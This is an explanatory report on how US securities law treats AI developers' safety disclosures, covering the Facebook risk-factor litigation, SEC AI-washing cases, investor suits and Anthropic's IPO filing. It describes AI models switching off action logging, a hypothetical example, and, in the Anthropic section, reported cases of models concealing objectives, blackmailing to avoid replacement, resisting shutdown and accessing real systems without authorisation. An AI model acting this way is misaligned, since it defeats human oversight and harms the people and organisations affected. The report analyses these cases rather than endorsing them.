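Back in the trial court, Judge Edward Davila ruled in February 2026 that the investors had adequately alleged intent, at least for the original misuse of the data (Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The investors cited internal communications suggesting that Facebook's leaders knew Cambridge Analytica held more than 40 million user profiles.

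Facebook argued that newspapers had already told the market the truth. Davila found that most of the articles mentioned the data only in passing, and that some of the others included denials. He also rejected the argument that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". A 10-K is meant to inform the market, so a false statement in one misinforms it. An AI developer could make much the same excuse for a vague sentence deep in a filing.

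Davila dismissed two other theories about the risk factors, largely because the investors had not pursued them on appeal. In August 2026, more than eight years after the first complaint, the investors asked him to let the case proceed on behalf of everyone who bought Facebook shares between February 2017 and July 2018, according to MLex's *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026).

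Other proceedings have led to settlements or awards sooner. The SEC settled its own case over Facebook's hypothetical wording for $100 million in 2019. A Delaware court approved a $190 million settlement of claims that directors had mishandled the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M*, 2026). A New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its privacy practices (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). False safety promises may cost a company more when they mislead users than when they mislead investors.

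### How other courts differ

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, has been much more favorable to companies. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), investors complained that KFC's owner had warned of food-safety problems as only a possibility after chicken from its Chinese suppliers had failed tests. The court held that a warning about future harm generally does not mislead a reasonable investor about the present. The decision is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, and Ikuta expressly declined to follow it. Still, its facts closely resemble the situation of an AI developer with bad test results.

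The Third Circuit considers whether the exact harm the company warned of had already begun. In *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017), a maker of surgical implants had warned that losing a distributor could reduce its sales, without mentioning that it had just dropped one. The court found that the warning was not misleading because the investors had not shown that sales were already suffering when the company gave it. Facebook would probably have won under that approach.

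*Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures* (Kocinski, 2025) calls the Ninth Circuit's position an outlier. The investors in the Facebook case denied that the circuits really conflicted. The Department of Justice supported them before the Supreme Court, arguing that a warning can mislead by hiding past incidents even when harm to the business is far from certain. The justices did not resolve the disagreement. In AI, the disagreement may matter most to SpaceX, which is headquartered in Texas, in the Fifth Circuit.

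### The usual defences

Companies can defend vague praise of themselves as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. In the Google+ case, Alphabet defeated the claims about ten other statements, mostly on this ground. One was Pichai's assurance that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program", made while the company was allegedly hiding the bug. In the Facebook case, the Ninth Circuit rejected claims about the company's commitment to "transparency and control" on a different ground. Those statements were not false when Facebook made them, because they did not assure users that they controlled their data. But the court let the investors sue over Mark Zuckerberg's statement that every person controls who sees their content. By the same logic, an AI developer can probably call safety its highest priority whatever its tests show. It takes a much bigger risk if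 it announces that it will not sell any model until the model has passed a particular test.

A second defence protects honest opinions. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The case concerned a registration statement, but the Ninth Circuit has applied the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

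Suppose a developer writes, "We believe our models remain under reliable human control." If it ran serious tests and its managers believe the sentence, the sentence can be wrong without being fraudulent. If it ran no tests, or its safety team had concluded the opposite, investors would have a good argument that the sentence was a half-truth. One engineer's worries would not normally be enough to support that argument, since the Court accepted that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence. Developers therefore have a lot of latitude in stating such opinions, because experts disagree about what the tests mean.

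The 1995 statute added a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. Investors cannot sue over such a statement if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour does not apply to enforcement actions by the SEC or to statements made in initial public offerings.

Twitter once benefited from the safe harbor for forward-looking statements. It did not reveal that a software bug was affecting an advertising product it was rebuilding, but it did tell investors that the work would take several quarters and was "not there yet". By contrast, the Ninth Circuit found Facebook's warning that it could not provide "absolute security" too broad to be meaningful when Facebook allegedly knew of a specific breach. An AI developer that forecasts safer models next year should get the protection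 if it admits that its present models have problems. The protection would not cover a statement about what its models did last month, because that is not a forecast.

### A worked example

The developer in the earlier example is worth $1 trillion, with two billion shares at $500 each. In November its testers give a new model 200 long tasks, and in 14 of them the model switches off the software that records its actions. The head of safety reports this to the chief executive in a memo, adding that a repair will take six months and that customers would be alarmed to hear of the problem. In February the company writes in its 10-K, "Our models could evade human oversight, which could harm our reputation and results." In June a newspaper publishes the memo. The share price falls 8% over two days, to $460.

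In the Ninth Circuit, investors can argue that by writing "could", the company presented as a possibility something it had already seen 14 times. The company's best answer is that it was warning about real use, where nothing had gone wrong, and that testers design their tasks to provoke bad behaviour. *Alphabet* and *Facebook* do not settle this, because in both cases outsiders had gained access to real people's data. But the sentence in the 10-K does not distinguish between tests and real use, and most readers would probably take it to mean that nobody had yet seen a model do this. The claim would have a fair chance of surviving a motion to dismiss in California but a poor one in Ohio.

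The memo and the fall in the share price help show that the finding was material. The company would reply that everyone knows AI models misbehave in tests. That reply would be stronger if the company had published similar results for its earlier models, since investors would then have learned less from the memo.

Intent looks easy to prove here, because the chief executive read the memo and then signed the 10-K. If the testers had kept the result to themselves, the investors' claim would probably fail. The intent requirement therefore seems to reward executives who avoid bad news, although a company that never passes such findings to its executives may break the SEC's rule on disclosure procedures, as First American did.

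Anyone who bought shares between February and June could rely on the presumption from *Basic*. They would then have to work out how much of the loss came from the truth. If other AI companies' shares fell by 3% on the same two days, about $15 of the $40 fall has nothing to do with the memo:

$40 − $15 = $25 per share

An investor who bought 100 shares at $500 could claim about $25 a share, or $2,500. If investors bought 300 million shares in those months and still held them in June, their combined claim would be about $7.5 billion. They would probably settle for much less.

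The usual defences would not help the company much. The sentence is too specific to be puffery and does not express an opinion. It is partly about the future, but the investors are complaining about tests the company had already run.

Now suppose the same events happen, but neither the 10-K nor anything else the company has published mentions oversight. The memo leaks, the shares fall to $460, and the investors lose just as much money. Under *Macquarie* they have no claim under part (b), because there is no statement about oversight that the omission could make misleading. They could look for a different misleading statement, perhaps in a 10-Q that reported no material changes to the risk factors, or try the untested argument that the silence was part of a fraudulent scheme. The SEC could still bring a case if Item 105 or Item 303 required the company to disclose the problem.

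### Whether liability makes companies say less

In the example, the company that gives a weak warning faces a claim of up to $7.5 billion, while a company that gives none may face no claim. In his dissent, Bumatay quoted *Matrixx*, in which the Supreme Court said that companies can limit what they have to disclose "by controlling what they say to the market". A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish fewer test results and shorter descriptions of its safeguards, since any sentence in them could turn out to be a half-truth. The lawyer might also discourage memos like the one in the example, and losing those would be worse for safety than a 10-K with little detail.

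Companies have more trouble staying silent about risks in a 10-K than in a blog post, because Item 105 requires them to disclose material risks and because they want warnings on file in case investors sue. Facebook's supporters predicted the opposite problem, that companies afraid of the Ninth Circuit would fill their filings with every past incident. The Department of Justice thought this danger was not serious enough to justify rejecting the ruling. Both predictions could be partly right, with developers writing longer risk factors in their filings and giving less detail in the documents they publish voluntarily. Outsiders would then be worse off, because they learn more from the voluntary documents.

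The standard reply is that investors pay less for shares in companies that stay silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the argument in 1981. It can be illustrated with four developers whose shares would be worth $70, $90, $110 and $130 if investors could see their safety test results. If all four say nothing, investors pay the average, $100. The two best developers gain by publishing their results, and once they do, the average value of the silent developers' shares drops to $80. The $90 developer then has a reason to publish too, after which investors know that the remaining developer's shares are worth $70.

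The argument assumes that investors know all four developers have results to publish. Suppose there are four more developers with the same range of values, none of which has run the tests, and that investors cannot tell who has. The $110 and $130 developers that did test still publish. Six companies stay silent: the four that never tested, worth $100 on average, and the two with the worst results. Their average value is:

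(4 × $100 + $70 + $90) ÷ 6 ≈ $93

The $90 developer now does better by keeping quiet, and the $70 developer sells its shares for $23 more than they are worth. AI safety testing is probably closer to this second case, because developers choose their own tests and investors often cannot know which ones a company has run. A developer with good results also has less reason to publish than in the model, because it too could be sued if a later test contradicts those results.

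## SEC cases and investor lawsuits over AI claims

So far, the SEC and private investors have brought cases against companies mostly for making their AI sound better than it was, which is known as AI washing, or for promising AI sales that did not follow. The few cases about safety mainly concern self-driving vehicles.

### The SEC's AI-washing cases

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two small investment advisers. Delphia, based in Toronto, told clients that it fed data about their spending and social media use into an AI model that helped choose investments. It did not do this, and it made misleading statements from August 2019 until August 2023, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the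 claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the charges, according to CFO Brew's *SEC cracks down on AI washing* (2024).

Three months later the SEC sued Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko, a start-up that said it used AI to find job candidates from under-represented groups. She had allegedly raised at least $21 million using false customer and revenue figures. In October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar Capital, which had raised nearly $4 million by describing an AI trading platform that did not exist. Rimar's chief executive paid over $460,000 and accepted a five-year ban from the securities industry, and a board member paid $60,000, according to Seward & Kissel (2024).

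Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, was the first listed company to face such a case. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had not told investors that another company owned the technology it used at first. Presto had also claimed that its system removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to step in on most orders. The SEC also faulted Presto's procedures for checking what went into its filings, the same weakness it had punished at First American. It settled the case without a fine, partly because Presto was short of money.

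In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. Saniger had raised more than $42 million by saying that Nate's AI could complete purchases on almost any website without human help. According to the charges, the AI completed close to none of the purchases, and contract workers abroad made the purchases by hand. The SEC asked the court to impose a financial penalty.

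Prosecutors, rather than the SEC, have led some cases. In November 2024 they charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, whose start-up AllHere made a chatbot for schools, with securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft (US Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). She had allegedly told investors that AllHere earned $3.7 million in a year when it earned about $11,000. In April 2026 prosecutors indicted the chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, a listed company that had gone bankrupt, for allegedly defrauding investors and banks.

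The SEC's cases from autumn 2026 are cruder, ordinary swindles that used AI as a selling point. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes one in which two shell companies allegedly impersonated advisers at well-known firms, lured more than 300 people onto a fake AI platform for trading cryptocurrency, and took $12.5 million. *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (Claims Journal, 2026), from the same week, reports losses of more than $15 million in fake AI trading schemes.

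All these defendants were small, and the penalties would be negligible for a company worth $1 trillion. The false statements were also easy to check once the SEC had the documents, because it only had to establish whether the AI existed and did the work claimed. It is much harder to establish whether a developer has understated the danger of a real model.

A Texas case concerned safety more directly, but it fell under consumer law. In September 2024 the state's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, referring to how often the tool made serious invented statements. The attorney general said the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces paid no fine but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to warn customers about harmful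 uses.

### The SEC unit and its priorities

In February 2025 the SEC created the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, with about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists. Its list of targets begins with fraud that uses AI and includes listed companies' misleading statements about cybersecurity. SEC officials have continued to call AI washing a priority through 2026, according to the website State of AI.

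The unit belongs to an enforcement division that has lost hundreds of staff in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, down from 583 two years earlier. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, does not treat the number of cases as a measure of success. He wants staff to concentrate on fraud, market manipulation, insider trading and false financial reporting, especially where small investors lose money, and to charge individuals as well as companies.

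Woodcock has said that the SEC is examining what AI companies disclose. He told Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, that his main concern was accurate disclosure of material information "so that investors know what they're getting into". That could include a known safety problem, but the background to the interview was investors' fear of an AI bubble inflated by circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers invest in each other and buy each other's products. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that Woodcock's staff are looking for two types of AI fraud: scams that use AI to fool people on social media, and companies' failure to disclose properly how they use AI.

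### How often investors sue, and over what

Investors file far more AI cases than the SEC does. They usually sue through a class action, in which one investor represents everyone who bought the shares during a certain period. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), compiled with Stanford Law School, counts 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026 and 16 in the whole of 2025. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) counts 18 and 17 for the same periods. The totals differ because each firm has to decide how much of a complaint must be about AI for the case to count.

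CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) provides the most detailed breakdown. Economists at the consulting firm read the complaints in 87 suits filed between 2021 and March 2026 and sorted the suits into categories that can overlap.

| Investors allege that the company misled them about | Suits | Example of an allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI products, or revenue from them | 67 | CoreWeave played down its reliance on a single data-centre supplier |
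| What its AI could do (AI washing) | 37 | Opendoor said an algorithm set its house prices when people were setting them |
| Limitations or failures of its AI | 25 | Opendoor's algorithm could not adapt when the housing market changed |
| AI-related risks | 24 | Reddit played down the visitors it was losing to Google's AI search results |
| AI research or investment | 19 | LivePerson diverted money from its main AI product |
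| Tests of its AI | 7 | Evolv helped shape a supposedly independent report on its weapons scanners |
| The cost of AI | 6 | Oracle understated what its AI infrastructure would cost |
| Its use of AI at all | 1 | CVS secretly used AI to refuse elderly patients' care |

Of the 25 suits about limitations or failures, 19 also allege AI washing, so the supposedly hidden failure is usually that the product did not work as well as the company had said, not that it was dangerous. Suits in the risk category also tend to concern business problems. Reddit, for example, allegedly concealed the risk that another company's AI would take its visitors.

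*Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) sorted 51 suits differently and also found that AI washing was the most common allegation, appearing in 33 suits. Eighteen suits alleged that a company had failed to disclose risks or limitations, and six alleged that an algorithm had failed.

### The Microsoft suit

On 12 June 2026 a shareholder sued Microsoft and several of its executives in federal court in Washington state over Copilot, its AI assistant. The suit covers people who bought Microsoft securities between 1 May 2025 and 28 January 2026. During that time, the complaint alleges, the company praised Copilot's abilities and growing use while hiding four things, which The D&O Diary's *Microsoft Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) lists:

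- Copilot had serious problems with its branding, user experience, computing capacity and compatibility with other products.
- Microsoft's main in-house AI model ranked well below competitors on several benchmark tests.
- To catch up, Microsoft had to spend billions of dollars more and take computing capacity away from Azure, its profitable cloud business.
- As a result, few business customers were paying for Copilot, and it was losing market share.

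On 28 January Microsoft reported that Azure had grown more slowly than analysts expected and that it had spent $72.4 billion on capital investment in six months. It had sold 15 million paid Copilot seats, although more than 450 million people used the business software that Copilot works with. Its shares fell about 10% the next day.

The court appointed the National Pension Service, South Korea's public pension fund, as lead plaintiff on 8 September, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026). The lead plaintiff normally files a fuller complaint next, and the company then asks the judge to dismiss it.

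None of the four allegations concerns safety. The complaint treats undisclosed test results as something investors would want to know, which could help a plaintiff in a safety case. But the results matter to this suit because they showed the model was weak and therefore hard to sell.

The Microsoft suit also distorts the statistics on AI-related cases. Cornerstone Research calculates that companies facing AI-related suits filed in the first half of 2026 lost $385 billion in market value when the alleged truth came out, 73% of the total for all securities class actions. Microsoft probably accounts for most of that sum, because it was worth more than $3 trillion and its shares fell 10%.

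### Dismissals and settlements

AI suits do not seem to do better than other securities suits. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined all nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Judges dismissed at least some claims in every one. NERA counts 65 dismissals and 40 settlements among securities class actions of all kinds that ended in the first half of 2026, a dismissal rate of about 62%.

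Investors suing over AI claims do best when former employees can describe what the company actually did. A New York judge let investors' claims against GigaCloud proceed because former IT and supply-chain employees said the company relied on manual calculations, though it had claimed to use "complex AI software". In Connecticut, a suit over a health company's data platform survived after former employees said the platform had never existed, according to Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation*. Investors suing over a hidden safety finding would need similar help from insiders.

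A May 2026 ruling could make suits over risk warnings harder to win in New York, where investors file many AI cases. In *Smith v. The Gap*, the clothing retailer had warned that it might misjudge demand when it allegedly already had. The Second Circuit held that such a warning can mislead, but that nobody would take this one to mean Gap had made no mistakes, because every clothing retailer makes them. An AI developer could make the same argument about jailbreaks, the rewordings that get a model to answer forbidden requests, since users find them in every model. The argument would be weaker for a specific incident, because the court distinguished risks found throughout an industry from "event-driven" ones.

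Settlements have been small, with one exception. Shah and colleagues found eight AI-related suits that had settled by January 2026, for a median of about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. The average was about $33 million, which makes the total about $264 million. TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks, paid $189 million of that, or 72%.

### Suits about safety

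The TuSimple suit was largely about safety. In April 2022 one of its trucks, driving itself with people on board, suddenly turned left on an Arizona motorway and hit a concrete barrier. The public learned the details from a newspaper that August, and the shares fell. Investors alleged that TuSimple had overstated its commitment to safety, rushed its testing to beat competitors, and failed to disclose dealings with a related Chinese company. The settlement shows that hiding the dangers of an AI system can be expensive, although it covered all of these claims and not only those about safety.

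Investors in General Motors had more difficulty when they sued over Cruise, its robotaxi company, whose permits California suspended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. In March 2025, a Michigan judge dismissed their claim over Cruise's statement that its cars were "safer than a human driver", because they had described erratic driving by the cars without showing that people drove any better. She let them pursue a claim over another statement, that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop", because staff helped to operate them. A judge in California dismissed a suit alleging that Tesla had exaggerated its cars' ability to drive without intervention, because the investors had no specific facts from the time showing that the cars could not do it.

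The Cruise ruling is discouraging for anyone who wants to challenge a general safety claim about an AI model. To disprove a developer's claim that its model is safer than its competitors', investors need comparable test results for all the models, which only the developer may have. A factual statement about how the developer operates, such as a claim that a person reviews every risky action, is easier to disprove.

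Evolv's scanners and CVS's algorithm also raise public safety questions. Evolv sold its AI scanners to places such as schools, and investors alleged that it had concealed the scanners' failure to detect certain weapons. The CVS complaint is unusual because the practice that allegedly harmed patients also increased profits for a time. Investors could sue only by arguing that the profits depended on this practice and that it was too risky to last.

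The closest match to a lawsuit over a concealed AI safety finding is an older suit against Meta over the "Facebook Files", internal documents that a former employee leaked in 2021. Investors allege that Meta assured the public its platforms were safe for young people when its own research had found serious harm to teenagers. In December 2025 they asked the court to let the case proceed as a class action, according to MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025). The suit is about social media, but a developer that published reassuring statements about a chatbot while its researchers reported harm to users would be in much the same position.

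In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real, said the passage was a mistake and removed it. Lawmakers criticized the company, but investors have seemed less troubled. On a later day when the chatbots and child safety were again in the news, Meta's shares closed up 0.09%, according to the investor website Finviz.

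People who are harmed by a company's AI can sue it without owning its shares. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit against Meta by victims of a share scam, who say the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools to make their advertisements. The victims are suing over money they lost in the scam, not over Meta's statements to its shareholders.

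### Why investors seldom sue over hidden dangers

The main reason is that investors can claim only for losses, and disappointing sales reliably cause them. Disappointing sales also come to light within months, when a company that has exaggerated demand for its AI must publish its revenue. Nothing comparable forces a company to disclose a test result it has hidden. TuSimple's crash became a securities case after a newspaper reported it and the share price dropped.

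A dangerous capability may be good news for shareholders. A model that can break into well-defended networks is probably also very good at programming, which customers pay for. If its developer kept quiet about the result, the share price might have been too low rather than too high, and people who bought at that price would not have been harmed. A failure of control is a more plausible basis for a suit, because few customers want an agent that ignores instructions or uses passwords nobody gave it.

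Even when a safety problem lowers the share price, damages are hard to calculate. Rhode Island's pension fund sued Boeing over its assurances about aircraft safety. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, reversed an order allowing the case to proceed as a class action because the fund had not explained how it would calculate how much the alleged deception had inflated the share price on any given day. That calculation would be even harder in a case against an AI developer whose staff became gradually more worried over a year of testing.

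Timing may partly explain why there have been few suits against developers of general-purpose models. SpaceX and Anthropic listed only in 2026, and securities suits often follow months or years after the statements they challenge. Companies in two of the most safety-conscious markets for AI, self-driving vehicles and medicine, were sued earlier because they were already listed and their failures were visible. Suits against developers of general-purpose models could increase quickly after a serious accident.

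The SEC is better placed than investors are to bring a case over a concealed danger, because it does not have to prove a loss. Its AI-washing cases show that it will act over small sums and against private companies, and it has also inquired into whether OpenAI misled its investors. But the AI-washing cases were about exaggeration, and Woodcock's stated priorities give his staff little reason to look for concealed safety tests.

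### Mandatory arbitration

A company may be able to keep investors' claims out of court by putting a mandatory arbitration clause in its charter or bylaws, which requires shareholders to take disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one by one. For decades SEC staff discouraged such clauses by withholding the approval a company needs before selling shares to the public. The investment firm Carlyle dropped such a clause from its plans in 2012 after the SEC and others objected.

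The SEC reversed this position in a policy statement on 17 September 2025. It said that a mandatory arbitration clause would no longer affect its decision whether to let a registration statement take effect. Staff would instead check that the company had described the clause adequately. The SEC reasoned that federal law favours arbitration and that the securities statutes do not override it. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw dissented, warning that shareholders would no longer be able to bring claims together and in public.

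Delaware, where a majority of large US companies are incorporated, amended its corporate law in 2025, and many lawyers read the amendment as forbidding clauses that bar shareholders from suing in its courts. They disagree about whether it covers federal securities claims and whether federal arbitration law overrides it. The restriction does not apply to SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas, but Anthropic is a Delaware company and would have to overcome it before adopting such a clause.

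The policy has not reduced the number of lawsuits so far. Alston & Bird's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) notes that investors were on course to file a record number in 2026 despite predictions that arbitration and weaker SEC enforcement would discourage them.

If AI developers adopted these arbitration clauses, investors would lose money and the public would learn less about the companies. Much of what is known about Google's decision not to disclose the Google+ bug comes from a public complaint and a published court opinion. Arbitration usually produces neither. An investor who had lost $2,500 would also be unlikely to pay for lawyers and experts on their own, so many claims would never be filed. The SEC could still sue, because a clause between a company and its shareholders does not bind the government.

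## What Anthropic and SpaceX had to disclose to go public

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time is liable to the buyers for a false statement in its registration statement, even if nobody at the company knew it was false. This rule comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. An investor who sues over a misleading 10-K, by contrast, has to prove fraud. If securities law can make an AI developer reveal a safety problem, it is therefore most likely to do so in a first offering. SpaceX, whose AI business xAI makes the Grok chatbot, took on Section 11 liability in June 2026, and Anthropic did in November.

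### Why the law is strictest before a first offering

In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called a company's liability under Section 11 "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Section 11 differs from Rule 10b-5 on almost every point that makes fraud suits hard to win.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement likely to influence investors | The registration statement |
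| State of mind | Investors must prove intent or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company |
| Silence | No claim under part (b) for a pure omission | Investors can sue if an SEC rule required the missing fact |
| Cause of the loss | Investors must prove that the truth caused it | The company must prove that something else caused it |
| Forecasts | Safe harbour for forecasts with meaningful warnings | No statutory safe harbour in a first offering |

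Take the earlier example, in which a developer warned only that its models "could" evade oversight, and its shares fell from $500 to $460 when a newspaper revealed that testers had already seen this happen. Suppose the company had put that warning in a registration statement and sold 100 million shares at $500. Investors who still held those shares when they sued could start by claiming the whole fall:

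($500 − $460) × 100 million = $4 billion

If the company proved that $15 of the $40 came from a general decline in AI shares, the claim would drop to $2.5 billion. The claim would not depend on whether the chief executive had read the testers' memo, so executives would gain much less by avoiding bad news. Investors could sue even if the company had written nothing about oversight, as long as Item 105 or Item 303 required it to disclose the problem.

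Directors, underwriters (the investment banks that sell the shares) and the executives who sign the registration statement are also liable. Unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully and had good reason to believe the statement was accurate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counts 22 underwriters on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for investors. Each had a financial reason to ask what the company's safety staff knew.

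SEC staff also read the document before the company can sell any shares. They send written comments, and the company replies and amends its text until the staff have no more comments. They often ask whether a risk the company describes as possible has already happened. Even so, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for the document's accuracy.

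Section 11 still lets companies stay silent about some things. Item 303 covers only trends that management knows about, and *Omnicare* protects sincere opinions in a registration statement. The Supreme Court also confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that investors have to show their own shares came from the registered offering. That becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling on the same exchange.

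### What Anthropic told investors, and what it had already published

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Many are ordinary warnings about staff, regulation and the cost of computing power. Others concern dangers in Anthropic's own models, and almost all of those dangers were already public.

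Anthropic warned that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that people inside the company shared this concern with outside researchers and regulators. It also told investors that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

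Neither point would have surprised anyone who followed the company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In May 2025, the company introduced stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. The S-1's "have demonstrated" is a stronger claim than that announcement's "cannot rule out". Anthropic also warned in the S-1 that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, a financial risk that a safety report would be unlikely to mention.

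The warnings about oversight are more specific to Anthropic. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". The models could also work faster than people can review, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Since the models write much of the company's code and do some of its safety research, their bad behaviour could damage the work meant to prevent it.

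Anthropic had reported parts of this before. In September 2025 it published test results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's output sometimes included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Its August 2026 risk report, one of the periodic assessments it publishes under its safety policy, had a section on models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of that section six days before the S-1 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The S-1 brought these concerns to people who would never read a risk report, but a specialist would have learned little from it.

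Anthropic also told investors that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It had published the underlying experiment in 2025. Testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. In a later simulation that combined a threat of shutdown with conflicting goals, it used blackmail 96% of the time, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Anthropic had also reported that models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward no longer did this in the same tests. An investor could judge the risk better from those results than from the phrase "resembling blackmail".

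Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model obtained administrator access and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

Three of these incidents had been public since 30 July, when *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported them. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the fourth on 10 September. Anthropic found the first three in a review of its test records that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). OpenAI's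 disclosure prompted the review. Anthropic's draft S-1 had been with the SEC for seven weeks when the review began, and Anthropic published the results without waiting for the prospectus.

The four incidents were already public, but because Anthropic described them again in its registration statement, investors can now sue if the account is wrong in an important respect, without proving that anyone lied. Their claim over the incident reports alone would have been much weaker. Anthropic also avoided the mistake that Alphabet and Facebook were sued over, which was describing a risk as hypothetical after it had happened. It told investors that people "have been" able to circumvent its safeguards and might do so again, not only that they "could".

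### The November amendments

On one subject Anthropic told investors something it had not announced elsewhere. It concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy in force since July, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. The earlier pace is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic made before AI contributed much to its research. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead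 to even faster progress. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling.

The threshold matters for safety because a company whose research speeds up has less time to test each new model. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that its models' capabilities might advance faster than the safety measures for them.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. Its original S-1, filed on 26 October, warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In its first amendment, filed on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that this had already occurred and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The *Facebook* ruling encourages admissions like this, which replace a hypothetical risk with an actual event.

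In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data.

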